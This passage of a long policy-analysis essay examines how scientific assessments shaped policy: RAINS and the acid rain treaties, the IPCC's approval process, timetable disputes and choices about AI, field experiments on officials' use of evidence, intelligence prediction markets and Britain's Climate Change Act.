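In June 1992 Amann and colleagues gave the treaty's modelling task force 11 scenarios. Under governments' existing plans, emissions would fall by 39 per cent between 1980 and 2000, but 22 per cent of Europe's ecosystems would still receive more than their critical load. Other scenarios set various limits on the sulphur reaching each area.

*How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) reports that the negotiators had been set on another equal cut, this time of 60 per cent. Equal cuts look fair, and unequal ones can put a country's industry at a disadvantage. The negotiators changed their minds slowly, as sample calculations showed that targeted cuts would protect nature better and save several billion euros a year. One scenario would leave only 7 per cent of ecosystems above their critical loads, compared with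 30 per cent in 1990. Hordijk and Amann write that this scenario became the basis of the 1994 sulphur protocol "with minor alterations".

Negotiators could also run the analysis themselves. After a few hours of training, officials with no technical background could use RAINS to answer their own questions, usually within minutes. An official who suspected that a proposal favoured neighbouring countries could change the target and see how each country's costs changed. The energy forecasts were based on governments' own policies, and IIASA reviewed the input data with individual countries.

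This probably helped with all three judgements that audiences make about an assessment. The results were salient because the questions came from the negotiations, and checking the data gave governments some reason to find the model credible and the process fair. NAPAP offered Congress nothing similar. Its final report ran to more than 6,000 pages, and Schindler doubted that any one scientist would read it all.

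Officials could run the model and change its targets, but few could have checked the critical loads, which involved a good deal of discretion. Countries mapped different species and ecosystems. Where a correction for other chemicals in the soil produced critical loads below zero, the modellers consulted the mapping centre and dropped the correction. Someone also had to decide whether to protect 95 per cent of the ecosystems in a grid square or only half. Patt (1998), in *Analytic Frameworks and Politics*, found that critical loads contained many of the same uncertainties and political choices as the cost-benefit analysis they replaced. People saw critical loads as more objective for a time, and this helped policy to move. Some of the model's credibility may therefore have come from users not noticing its weak points.

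### How much was due to design?

The European record only partly supports what this contrast suggests, that whether an assessment gets used depends on how well it is designed. Wettestad (1996), in *Acid Lessons*, calculates that the parties to the 1985 agreement cut their sulphur emissions by about 48 per cent overall, far more than the 30 per cent they had promised, and they had made that promise without using any model. Britain refused to sign and still cut its emissions by 37 per cent. Some of the decline had little to do with environmental policy and came from changes of fuel and the political upheaval in eastern Europe. RAINS therefore deserves little credit for the fall in pollution up to 1993.

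The model's effect is easier to see in the structure of the 1994 treaty, which gave countries different targets. These would have been difficult to work out or defend without a calculation like the one in RAINS. Even so, governments decided how far to follow it. Britain agreed to an 80 per cent cut by 2010, whereas the 1992 scenarios were for 2000, and Wettestad estimates that British emissions would still be about 50 per cent above the ideal level. The claim that negotiators made only minor changes comes from two people who led the model's development. Better evidence of the model's value is that governments used the same approach again for a broader treaty in 1999 and, IIASA reports, for its revision in 2012.

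RAINS's task was also easier than NAPAP's. European governments had already agreed to cut sulphur and needed help dividing up the cuts, while Americans were still arguing about whether to act. When Congress did act, it had less need for a model to allocate the cuts. The 1990 law capped power stations' total emissions and let companies trade permits, so plants that could cut cheaply had a reason to cut more and sell their spare permits. Like RAINS, trading shifts cuts to where they are cheapest, but it doesn't account for where the sulphur lands.

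NAPAP's design and its politics were also connected. Agencies of an administration that opposed controls ran the programme for most of its life. Pielke and Betsill cite a former head of one of those agencies, who said the final assessment was late largely because it did not support every part of Bush's plan. NAPAP's first director believed that publishing on time in 1985 would have kept the programme in step with Congress. That is possible, but Reagan was still president and the coal states could still block a bill.

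If Congress had waited for NAPAP's assessment and followed it closely, it might have cut sulphur by less and missed much of the benefit to health. *Acid rain in Europe and the United States* (Menz and Seip, 2004) concludes that acid rain did less harm on land than scientists had first feared, and that the main reason for cutting sulphur is now the effect of fine particles on human health. NAPAP's health research was mostly about whether acidified water would draw metals out of water systems, a concern Janetos calls largely hypothetical.

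## Climate change: the IPCC and its governments

European negotiators on acid rain could run the RAINS model themselves. Governments take a larger part in the assessment of climate change, and they approve its main summary sentence by sentence. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the body that does this work, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in 1988, and it now has 195 member governments. Shardul Agrawala recounts in a 1998 history of the panel's origins that American officials had pressed for a panel of governments, partly because some of them distrusted the independent scientists who were then calling for a climate treaty.

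### How the panel makes a report

The IPCC reviews published research and does none of its own. Volunteer scientists carry out the reviews in three working groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways of cutting emissions. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a workshop briefing, describes how a report is prepared. Experts first meet to draft an outline, and governments then agree it, so governments influence which questions the authors will answer. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the elected scientists who lead each working group choose among the nominees.

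The authors hold four week-long meetings and write a series of drafts. Outside experts review one draft, then experts and governments review the next, along with a first version of the "summary for policymakers". Authors must accept each comment or explain why they do not, and the panel later publishes the comments and replies. This work is growing. The first draft of a report on cities drew 30,000 comments, compared with 13,000 for the 2017 first draft of a report on 1.5°C of warming, according to slides from the IPCC's *Workshops on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems and on Methods of Assessment* (2026).

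Preparing an IPCC report can take three to four years and ends with a meeting of governments. They accept or reject the full report as a whole, but they negotiate the summary line by line and almost always decide by consensus. Authors attend and can object to changes that would contradict the chapters. A government can therefore get a true sentence softened or removed much more easily than it can insert a false one.

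### What approval buys and what it costs

A delegate at the UN climate talks who disputes a sentence in the IPCC's summary is disputing text their own government approved. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that negotiators there do not usually question the approved text. They can then spend their time on how to respond to the findings.

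The best-known dispute over wording took place in Madrid in November 1995, when delegates reviewed the summary of the second assessment's volume on physical science. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe the meeting in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). The scientists wanted to call the human influence on climate "appreciable". Saudi Arabia's delegate objected, and Bert Bolin, the panel's chair, also thought the word was too strong. Participants tried about 28 alternatives before Bolin proposed "discernible", and the approved summary refers to "a discernible human influence on global climate".

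The new word weakened the claim, since an influence can be detectable without being large. But it arguably fitted the evidence better, because the underlying chapter was about detection. A later dispute over that chapter did more damage. Its lead author, Benjamin Santer, revised it after the meeting to take account of comments from reviewers and governments. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, writing in the *Wall Street Journal*, accused the panel of corrupting peer review. The panel's officers replied that the revisions followed its rules. But government involvement, which had given the findings legitimacy with one audience, now hurt their credibility with another, because critics could portray the science as something governments had edited.

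Governments can also delete whole passages. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the 2014 assessment, described a session in Berlin at which delegates cut almost three quarters of the draft summary's text on that subject. He wrote that they would approve only text that made no government uncomfortable. The chapter kept the material, but ministers are much less likely to read it than the summary.

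### The glacier error and the review of 2010

Governments pay far less attention to the chapters than to the summary, and the panel's most embarrassing mistake was in a chapter. The 2007 assessment stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. The claim came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Glaciers of that size could not melt so quickly, and the panel admitted the error in January 2010.

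That March the UN secretary-general and the panel's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC worked. Its committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported in August. It judged the assessment process a success overall, but found that the authors had not properly dealt with reviewers' comments questioning the glacier passage. It also criticised authors for expressing high confidence in statements that were vague or had little evidence behind them.

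The governments adopted many of the reviewers' recommendations over the next two years. They created an executive committee that could act between sessions, a policy on conflicts of interest and a procedure for correcting errors. They also tightened the rules on sources that had not been peer-reviewed, and the panel gave authors new guidance on how to express uncertainty. The governments were less willing to share control. The reviewers had wanted outsiders on the executive committee and a full-time executive director, but the executive committee consists of the panel's own senior officers, and there is no executive director.

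### The first report and the convention of 1992

In its first assessment, finished in August 1990, the panel was certain that human emissions were raising the concentration of greenhouse gases and that this would warm the planet, but it could not yet tell whether the warming so far was natural. In December the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a treaty, and more than 150 countries signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Keating (2026) notes in *Q&A* that the convention's objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate.

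Governments adopted the general finding but left out the numbers. The IPCC had calculated that emissions of carbon dioxide and other long-lived gases would have to fall by more than 60 per cent immediately just to hold concentrations at their 1990 level. The convention set only a non-binding aim for industrial countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States had refused a binding target. As a group, the industrial countries roughly met the aim, mainly because the economies of the former Soviet bloc had collapsed, but American emissions rose by about 14 per cent.

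Governments might have agreed on a convention without the IPCC. Scientists had been calling for one since the mid-1980s, and the hot American summer of 1988 had put the subject in the news. Diplomats had just completed the Montreal Protocol and could copy its form, and the Rio summit gave them a deadline. The assessment's clearest contribution was to give governments a common account of the problem when they were about to negotiate, which they had lacked on ozone until 1986.

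### The 1.5°C report and the promise of net zero

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Small island states had fought for the lower figure, but there was little research on how to reach it, so the governments asked the IPCC for a special report by 2018. The report had more salience than most because the governments already wanted the answer.

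Governments approved the summary in October 2018. Its central result follows from a property of carbon dioxide: warming depends roughly on the total amount people have ever emitted, so temperatures keep rising until net emissions reach zero. The authors estimated that, from the start of 2018, the world could emit about 580 billion tonnes more and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. Emissions were about 42 billion tonnes a year. If they fell in a straight line to zero over T years, the total would be the area of a triangle:

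½ × 42 × T = 580, so T ≈ 28 years.

That gives a date of about 2045. In the IPCC's scenarios, emissions fall faster at first and more slowly later, reaching about 45 per cent below the 2010 level by 2030 and net zero around 2050.

The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait all belonged to the panel that approved the summary. But two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, they refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and wanted only to "note" it. They disputed the report's status but did not reopen the findings.

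The promises followed quickly. Britain put net zero by 2050 into law in June 2019, and European Union leaders endorsed the same date that December. China announced in September 2020 that it would reach carbon neutrality before 2060, and India chose 2070 a year later. The finding was probably so easy to adopt because it included a date. Any government can announce a year, but it can't work out from a global budget of 580 billion tonnes how much it may emit itself.

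The report was one of several causes. The Paris Agreement already called for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century, and Sweden had set a net-zero date in law in 2017. School strikes for the climate spread across Europe in the months after the report, and wind and solar power were becoming much cheaper. But the choice of 2050 is hard to explain without the report.

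### From pledges to emissions

A government gives up very little when it promises to reach net zero by 2050. Keeping the promise means closing power stations and replacing cars and boilers, and governments have a much weaker record of doing that than of making promises. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report* of November 2025 put global greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 at 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 2.3 per cent more than in 2023. Even if governments fully carried out their pledges for 2035, emissions that year would be only about 15 per cent below the 2019 level. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a cut of about 55 per cent, and limiting it to 2°C about 35 per cent.

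The same report projects warming of 2.8°C this century under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments keep their pledges. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the projection was 3 to 3.5°C. Cheaper clean energy accounts for part of the fall in projected warming, and nobody can say how much is due to the IPCC.

Execution has lagged partly because far more people depend on fossil fuels than ever depended on CFCs, and some countries rely on selling them for income. Better assessments would not remove the opposition this creates. Matiashe (2026) reports in *COP31 Ends in Deadlock, Leaving Ethiopia To Pick up the Pieces* that the annual climate conference of November 2026 ended without an overall political decision.

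### The dispute over the seventh assessment

The panel's seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023, and its members still have not agreed when to publish the three main reports. The dispute is about the "global stocktake", a review of collective progress that governments hold every five years under the Paris Agreement. The next one ends in late 2028. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes the October session in Addis Ababa, the sixth in a row that failed to settle the timetable.

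By then delegates had narrowed the choice to four schedules, which Bomzan (2026) lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. Under all four, the physical science report would appear in April or May 2028. Two would complete the set of reports by September or October of that year, and a third by February 2029. The slowest, based on submissions from Saudi Arabia and India, would end in July 2029. Even the fastest would finish after the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028.

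Countries that want the slower schedule argue that governments with few specialists cannot properly review long reports one after another. India adds that the panel has duties beyond supplying the stocktake. On the other side, the Netherlands said at the March session in Bangkok that later delivery would make the reports much less relevant to policy (Templeton and Wilkins, 2026, *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*). Developing countries are divided, with Kenya wanting more time and Bangladesh and many small island states wanting the reports ready for the stocktake.

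The complaint about capacity is real, even if Saudi Arabia, as an oil exporter, might have its own reasons to favour delay. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), more than 30 African governments warned that poor connections would make it hard for them to join the online session in December, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to take part. The dispute is between salience and legitimacy, because a report will be more useful if it is ready for the stocktake, but harder to reject if every government has had time to review it.

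Because the panel works by consensus, failing to decide favours the countries that prefer to wait. Jim Skea, the chair, had said that the reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed a timetable before the end of 2026. In December they postponed the decision to a March meeting in Singapore, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). If Skea was right, at least one report will now miss the stocktake, although governments never voted for that.

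The quarrel has also spread to the budget, because a budget has to assume a schedule. The panel depends on voluntary contributions and spent more than it received in both 2024 and 2025. At the March session its secretariat warned that, on current trends, the money would run out by the end of 2028. In December governments agreed a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise". Without a budget for that year, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it had.

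The United States, long one of the panel's largest funders, has largely left. In early 2025 it pulled out of a session in Hangzhou days before the start, CarbonCopy reported. NASA also ended its support for the staff of the working group on cutting emissions, which an American scientist co-chairs. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to withdraw from the IPCC and from the 1992 convention. American scientists can still become authors, because observer organisations may nominate them. The withdrawal makes the money problem worse, but the deadlock over the timetable began earlier, in January 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

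### Choices about AI

The sixth assessment took more than 700 authors several years and ran to about 8,000 pages. AI agents can already complete some systematic reviews in hours, so they could save the panel a lot of work. Governments approved a workshop on the subject in February 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025), and it took place in Reading a year later. In Bangkok, several countries asked for guidelines on AI, and Russia insisted that authors should not treat it as an authoritative source. But the governments could not agree on how to review the panel's rules, and any comprehensive policy on AI would need their consensus.

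Buck and colleagues divide the choices by task, starting with finding literature. An agent could screen new papers continuously and in many languages, but somebody has to decide where it searches. Searching only databases of peer-reviewed journals would miss government reports and much Indigenous knowledge, while a wider search would give authors many more sources of uneven quality to check.

AI could draft and update the IPCC's assessment of the literature while authors check the text. The authors would then spend less time arguing over what the evidence shows. Buck and colleagues regard that argument as part of the panel's value, because it is how hundreds of researchers reach a shared view. An AI draft, even an accurate one, would not produce that shared view, and it would not commit any government that had not negotiated the summary.

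The third task is communicating the results. People already use chatbots to read IPCC reports, and the panel could offer an official one. But two ministers who ask the same question about melting permafrost might get slightly different answers, which is awkward for an institution meant to provide one agreed account. Engineers can make a chatbot give the same answer every time, but if that answer misstates the report, everyone who asks will get the same mistake. Linking each answer to a passage in the report makes errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them.

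How these choices turn out will depend partly on what people outside the panel think of AI. Buck and colleagues explore this with four scenarios, which they present as thought experiments, not forecasts.

| Scenario | Attitude to AI | Who does most of the work | Main difficulty for the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of the agents | Acceptance | AI agents | Authors become checkers, and a cycle of several years seems slow |
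| Superior truth machine | High trust | People, with AI's help | Outsiders publish rival assessments written with AI |
| Anticipatory resistance | Wariness | People, with AI's help | Authors cannot keep up with the literature |
| Public backlash | Hostility | AI, where people still accept it | Critics use any sign of AI to discredit a report |

AI would make rival assessments much easier to produce than they were at the time of the joint ozone review. A government or lobby group could produce several plausible ones from the same literature and choose the one that suited it. In the scenario, people trust such reports because they see AI as politically unbiased. If audiences care more about who signed a report, these reports are less of a threat.

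Banning AI would not be neutral either. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which non-native English-speaking researchers needed 91 per cent more time to read a paper in English and 51 per cent more to write one. Translation and writing tools could help them take part on more equal terms, and they might see a ban as one more way for rich countries to keep control. But the best tools may be too expensive for many of these researchers.

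Buck and colleagues call the choices social as well as technical because a tool that makes a report more accurate could still make governments less willing to accept it. They present no measurements of how governments or the public would react, and they warn the panel against basing decisions on untested guesses about public opinion. They recommend research on how authors already use AI and how different audiences respond to it, though they expect the panel will have to make some decisions before the results are in.

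## Field studies of officials who were given evidence

The assessments of ozone, acid rain and climate change reached governments at the same time as lawsuits, elections or falling prices, so it is hard to tell what the assessments achieved by themselves. Economists have come closer to an answer on a smaller scale by giving research findings to randomly chosen officials and later comparing their actions with those of other officials.

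### What Brazilian officials would pay for research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that together covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Brazilian mayors are directly elected and have wide control over local policy, so a mayor who changes their mind can often change what the municipality does. A national association of municipalities let the researchers work at its conferences.

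The first experiment involved 764 officials, about half of them mayors. They estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their municipality. They could then buy the result of a real study of such a programme, knowing only where the study took place and how many people participated. The four available studies came from Jamaica, Colombia, Michigan and the United States as a whole.

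Officials bid for a study's result using tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. Each received 100 tickets and named the most they would give up to see the result, and a computer then drew a price at random. Officials who had offered at least that price paid it and saw the result, while the rest kept their tickets. Because their offers didn't affect the price, officials had no reason to overstate or understate what the result was worth to them. The average offer was about 45 tickets, worth roughly $36 judging by how officials traded tickets for shop gift cards. They offered about 9 per cent more for a large study than for a small one, but no more for a study from a developing country than for an American one.

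These offers came out of the officials' own winnings, and they may say little about what a municipality would spend. But they do suggest that most officials were curious, and the researchers could also check whether the results changed anyone's mind. They set most of the prices at zero, so that even officials who had offered little saw a result. Everyone who saw one then gave a new estimate for their own municipality. On average the answers fitted a simple formula:

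new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × study's result

On average, officials gave the study a weight, w, of about one third. Researchers measure such gains in standard deviations, and an extra year of Brazilian high school produces a gain of about 0.2. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 and then read a result of 0.1 would, with that weight, then expect 0.3.

About 28 per cent of officials did not change their estimate, and 15 per cent moved away from the result. Some of this variation is an artefact of the tablets, which accepted answers only in steps of 0.1 and so hid small changes and exaggerated others. Officials also gave large studies less extra weight than statistical theory recommends. The Colombian study had about 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one. Under standard assumptions, the ratio of the weight officials gave the study to the weight they gave their prior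 estimate, w/(1 − w), should also have been about 11 times as high. It was only 1.8 times as high.

### The briefing on reminder letters

In the second experiment, Hjort and colleagues studied what municipalities did. Their subjects were 1,818 mayors at a convention for new and re-elected mayors in late 2016. They randomly invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A Brazilian instructor described letters that remind people to pay their taxes, showed an example, and reviewed trials of such letters in several countries. Attendees took home a short printed summary.

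About 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and reached at least one official in 81 per cent of them. Of the municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32 per cent were sending some kind of tax reminder. The researchers estimate that a mayor's attendance raised the municipality's chance of sending reminders by 10 percentage points.

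The researchers compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, because the mayors who chose to attend were younger and more often had degrees than those who stayed away. They then scaled up the difference to allow for invited mayors who did not attend. An effect of 10 percentage points among the 38 per cent who attended implies a difference of about 4 points between the two whole groups, so inviting 100 mayors led about four more municipalities to send reminders. That is a good result for a short talk, but much smaller than the headline figure of 10 points.

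The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 21. The main reason to believe in an effect is that other evidence is consistent with it. Tax officials, who had not been at the session, reported about the same increase as the mayors, and both groups' beliefs about the letters were closer to the research than those of their counterparts elsewhere.

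It is less clear that the evidence persuaded the mayors. Some may never have considered the policy before the session, and a plain recommendation might have worked as well. The researchers acknowledge this. To isolate the effect of the evidence, they would have needed a third group of mayors who heard the recommendation without the studies.

### Which tested changes American cities kept

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) studies officials who had helped to run the research themselves, unlike the Brazilian mayors, who heard about research done elsewhere. Between 2015 and 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services, worked with 30 American cities on 73 randomised trials. Each trial tested a "nudge", a small change to a letter, postcard or email meant to influence what people do. In one trial,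 some people with unpaid traffic fines received the city's normal letter and others received a simpler one.

The cities had little reason to ignore the results, because the changes were cheap, local staff had helped to design them, and lawyers and managers had approved them before each trial began. Starting in March 2021, the researchers asked every department whether it had used the new version at any time after the trial. Departments had done so in 20 of 73 cases, or 27 per cent.

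The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference. The table gives the share of trials after which the city adopted a tested change.

| Type of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| No improvement | 25% |
| Improvement, but not statistically significant | 25% |
| Statistically significant improvement | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
| City's contact person had left | 19% |
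| City's contact person was still there | 33% |
| New communication | 12% (6 of 52) |
| Change to an existing communication | 67% (14 of 21) |

With only 73 trials, chance could explain every difference in the table except the last. Departments usually kept changes to letters they were already sending and usually dropped letters that had started with the trial. Cities dropped two of the new communications even though each had raised the outcome by more than 20 percentage points. Before publishing, the researchers asked 118 people, mainly academics and staff of nudge units, to predict the results. Their prediction for overall adoption, 32 per cent, was close, but they expected a gap of only 11 points between existing and new communications, and the actual gap was 55.

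After testing several explanations for the gap, DellaVigna and colleagues were left with what they call organisational inertia. If a department already sends a letter, somebody has the job of sending it and only has to use the new wording. After a trial of a new letter, the department has to find somebody to send it again. Cities that did not adopt a new communication sent nothing at all afterwards. Postage was probably not the reason, because the gap was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. The gap was also just as large between trials in the same city, so it could not be explained by better-run cities alone having more letters to begin with.

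This explanation is plausible, but nobody assigned existing and new letters at random. Departments may already send letters about the problems they care about most, and would then be more likely to act on any finding about those problems. Two other results make the pattern more believable. When the researchers reanalysed the Brazilian data, the briefing seemed to have more effect in municipalities that already sent reminders, although they note that another model could produce the same result. They also cite a 2019 study in which Kremer and others found that innovations funded by the US aid agency were more likely to spread if they used established distribution channels.

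The researchers also surveyed staff from 25 trials in which the nudge had worked but the city had not adopted it, along with 45 officials from outside the trials. Both groups said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence near the bottom. The cities got only about a third of the improvement they would have had by keeping every nudge that worked.

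### Good news and uncertain news

Officials can also misread a finding they are willing to use. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested for two mistakes: giving more weight to good news than to bad, and paying too little attention to how uncertain a result is. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only about a fifth were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers and aid agency employees.

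Participants estimated how much a hypothetical programme would raise school enrolment, and rated how likely they thought each of a range of possible effects was. The researchers then showed them invented results that were randomly better or worse than they had expected, and that came with wide margins of error, narrow ones or none. Afterwards the participants gave new estimates.

A careful reader's weight on the new result depends on how uncertain the result is:

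w = variance of old belief ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of result)

Suppose a participant expects a gain of 2 points and then sees a result of 4. If the belief and the result are equally uncertain, the weight on the result, w, is one half and the new estimate should be 3. If the result has four times the variance of the belief, w is one fifth and the estimate should be 2.4.

Participants tended to give more weight to good news than to bad. The difference was 0.17 in the analysis that allows for some noise in the answers. When the researchers kept only answers with weights between 0 and 1, it fell to 0.08 and could have been due to chance. Only just over half the answers were in that range, so many participants either found the exercise confusing or reasoned in a way the formula does not describe.

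Hjort and colleagues found no such bias among Brazilian officials. Their test was less direct, because whether a study counted as good news depended on what the official already believed. Vivalt and Coville decided at random who got good news, but they used made-up programmes. This evidence doesn't clearly favour either result.

The evidence for the second mistake is weaker. Participants often seemed to give uncertain results too much weight, but the estimates were noisy and the effect was not significant in some versions of the analysis. In another part of the survey, participants divided real money among cash payments to families, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choices. Those who saw wide margins of error gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash payments and 5.7 points more to research, so they had noticed the uncertainty. The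 way researchers present uncertainty also matters, as people responded more sensibly to a study's sample size than to the equivalent margin of error.

Neither mistake would have much effect here. In a simulation, a typical participant who had read six studies expected a gain of 4.5 points, while a careful reader would expect 4.1. The participant was also too confident, with a likely range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. Errors of that size could matter in a close decision, but they cannot explain why a city would abandon a letter that worked.

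### Cheap changes with few opponents

The Brazilian researchers chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial. The letters also bring in money that mayors want. The American cities had dealt with legal and political objections before their trials began. No industry stood to lose from these changes as coal companies did from controls on acid rain, so the trials cannot show how much evidence influences officials when there is organised opposition.

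Cities dropped nearly three quarters of changes that hardly anyone opposed, but larger reforms would not necessarily do even worse. City staff said they lacked their leaders' attention, and leaders pay much more attention to a treaty than to a postcard. A large reform has more opponents, but people are also less likely to forget to continue it.

The trials also measured responses to findings about how to achieve results officials already wanted. A conclusion about what a society should aim for has no effect size for officials to average with their own estimate. The mayors heard from prominent universities at a conference run by an organisation they trusted, and they might have reacted differently to an unfamiliar think tank or an AI system. Experiments on the public's response to AI advice are only indirect evidence about officials.

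### A prediction market inside American intelligence

Intelligence agencies exist partly to warn governments about wars, coups and weapons tests, so they ought to welcome a more accurate forecasting method. In 2010 the US agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. Participants used points instead of money to trade contracts that paid out if an event happened, such as a North Korean nuclear test by a certain date. If a contract that pays 100 points trades at 60, its price implies a chance of about 60 per cent.

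Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that about 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on the US intelligence community's prediction market before its funding ran out in 2020. Yet one person they interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market.

A second project, from 2010 to 2015, asked people to state probabilities directly. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, trained its forecasters, put them in groups and gave more weight to those with the best records. Its forecasts were more accurate than the market's. The agencies used its training material, but no one interviewed knew of any attempt to put such forecasts into finished reports.

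The market's advantage over ordinary analysts is less certain than its supporters suggest. Researchers found the market more accurate, but a published reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, points out that the conditions differed. People on the market chose which questions to answer and when to update their answers, while analysts usually have to write about assigned topics by a policymaker's deadline. Some of the market's lead may therefore have come from easier conditions, but that would not explain why analysts almost never consulted it, even as a second opinion.

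### Explanations for the neglect

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the projects. They sorted the answers under five possible obstacles, and one answer could count towards several. Sixty per cent of interviewees cited bureaucratic politics, 56 per cent a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 48 per cent ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 per cent mentioned difficulty using the tools, and 8 per cent difficulty following their methods.

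These percentages are a rough guide at best. The researchers found many of the interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, so people who had ignored the market were probably underrepresented. They also based the sorting on a question about how to make new forecasting initiatives permanent, not directly about why the old ones had failed. The remedy a person favours does not always show what caused the failure.

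The market's history better supports one part of the bureaucratic explanation, that nobody had the job of using the forecasts. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole US intelligence community, took over the market and then handed it back to the research agency that had helped set it up. That agency decided that running a finished system was outside its mission. No existing routine would carry the forecasts into a report, so they were in the same position as a city's new letter after its trial.

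Several interviewees also suggested that analysts saw the market as a threat because it gave a junior analyst's view the same standing as a senior one's and kept a record of who had been wrong. But these interviewees were mostly judging other people's motives.

Lack of interest is a problem of salience. One interviewee argued that few major decisions depend on whether the chance of an event is 20 or 40 per cent. Another said officials struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, and neither project collected that reasoning systematically. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, an essay by a former British Treasury adviser who now works as a forecaster, argues that senior officials often do not know which risks they should be looking at, and that precise answers to other people's questions do little to help them find out. This is a practitioner's impression, but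 it fits the complaints of the American interviewees.

Ignorance of the market's track record would be the easiest obstacle to remove. One analyst admitted to having had no idea the market was valuable and seeing it as something for bored colleagues. But one interviewee thought a few stories of accurate forecasts affecting senior policymakers' decisions would do more than any rigorous study of accuracy. City employees had likewise put stronger evidence near the bottom of their list.

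Many interviewees wanted a senior "champion" who would ask to see the forecasts. That would probably help, but the same could be said of any failed project, and the researchers had no successful project for comparison. Britain may offer one in Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting programme that the government set up under the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which gave it an institutional home from the start. INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme that worked with it, described it as the largest such effort supporting the British government, but we lack a count of how often its forecasts changed a report or a decision.

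American efforts have kept starting and stopping. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that the National Intelligence Council would try crowd forecasting again. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* has since urged the intelligence agencies to resume the work. Outside government, the research organisation RAND (2025) said in May 2025 that it aimed to build the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise for policy questions. RAND has since ended the programme and shut down its platform.

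Newer proposals would fit forecasts into work that analysts already do. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as an addition to established methods such as scenario planning. The experience of the American cities suggests that this approach is more likely to succeed than another separate platform.

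A stronger measure would require analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement. Sixty per cent of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed supported this. One said analysts would invest in the tool only if they had to use it. Opponents expected analysts to resent the rule or comply without thinking, and one warned it would "incentivize checking a box".

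## Advisers whom the law requires governments to answer

A duty to respond is a legal obligation on a government to answer advice publicly, usually by a deadline and with reasons. A rule that made analysts explain any disagreement with a crowd forecast would be a small version of this. Britain has had a duty to respond in climate policy since 2008, when Parliament passed the Climate Change Act. The Act set up the Climate Change Committee, a small group of independent experts who advise ministers and report every year on the ministers' progress. Because ministers have to reply in writing, researchers can count how often they agreed.

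### How the Climate Change Act works

Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) traces the idea to two Friends of the Earth campaigners, who drafted a bill in 2005 because they thought the government's climate plan was poor. Labour ministers resisted until David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, took up the campaign and Labour risked being the only major party against it. In October 2008, 465 MPs voted for the Act, and only five Conservatives voted against it.

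The Act's target for 2050 was originally an 80 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels. Parliament raised it to net zero in 2019, on the committee's advice.

Ministers divide the path to 2050 into five-year carbon budgets, each limiting the country's total emissions over the period. They must set each budget about 12 years before it starts, so that businesses and later governments can plan. The committee first recommends a level, and a minister who chooses a different one must publish the reasons. Both Houses of Parliament then vote, and either can reject the budget, according to *Analysis*, a briefing by the think tank ECIU. Once a budget is law, ministers can change it only if circumstances have changed significantly.

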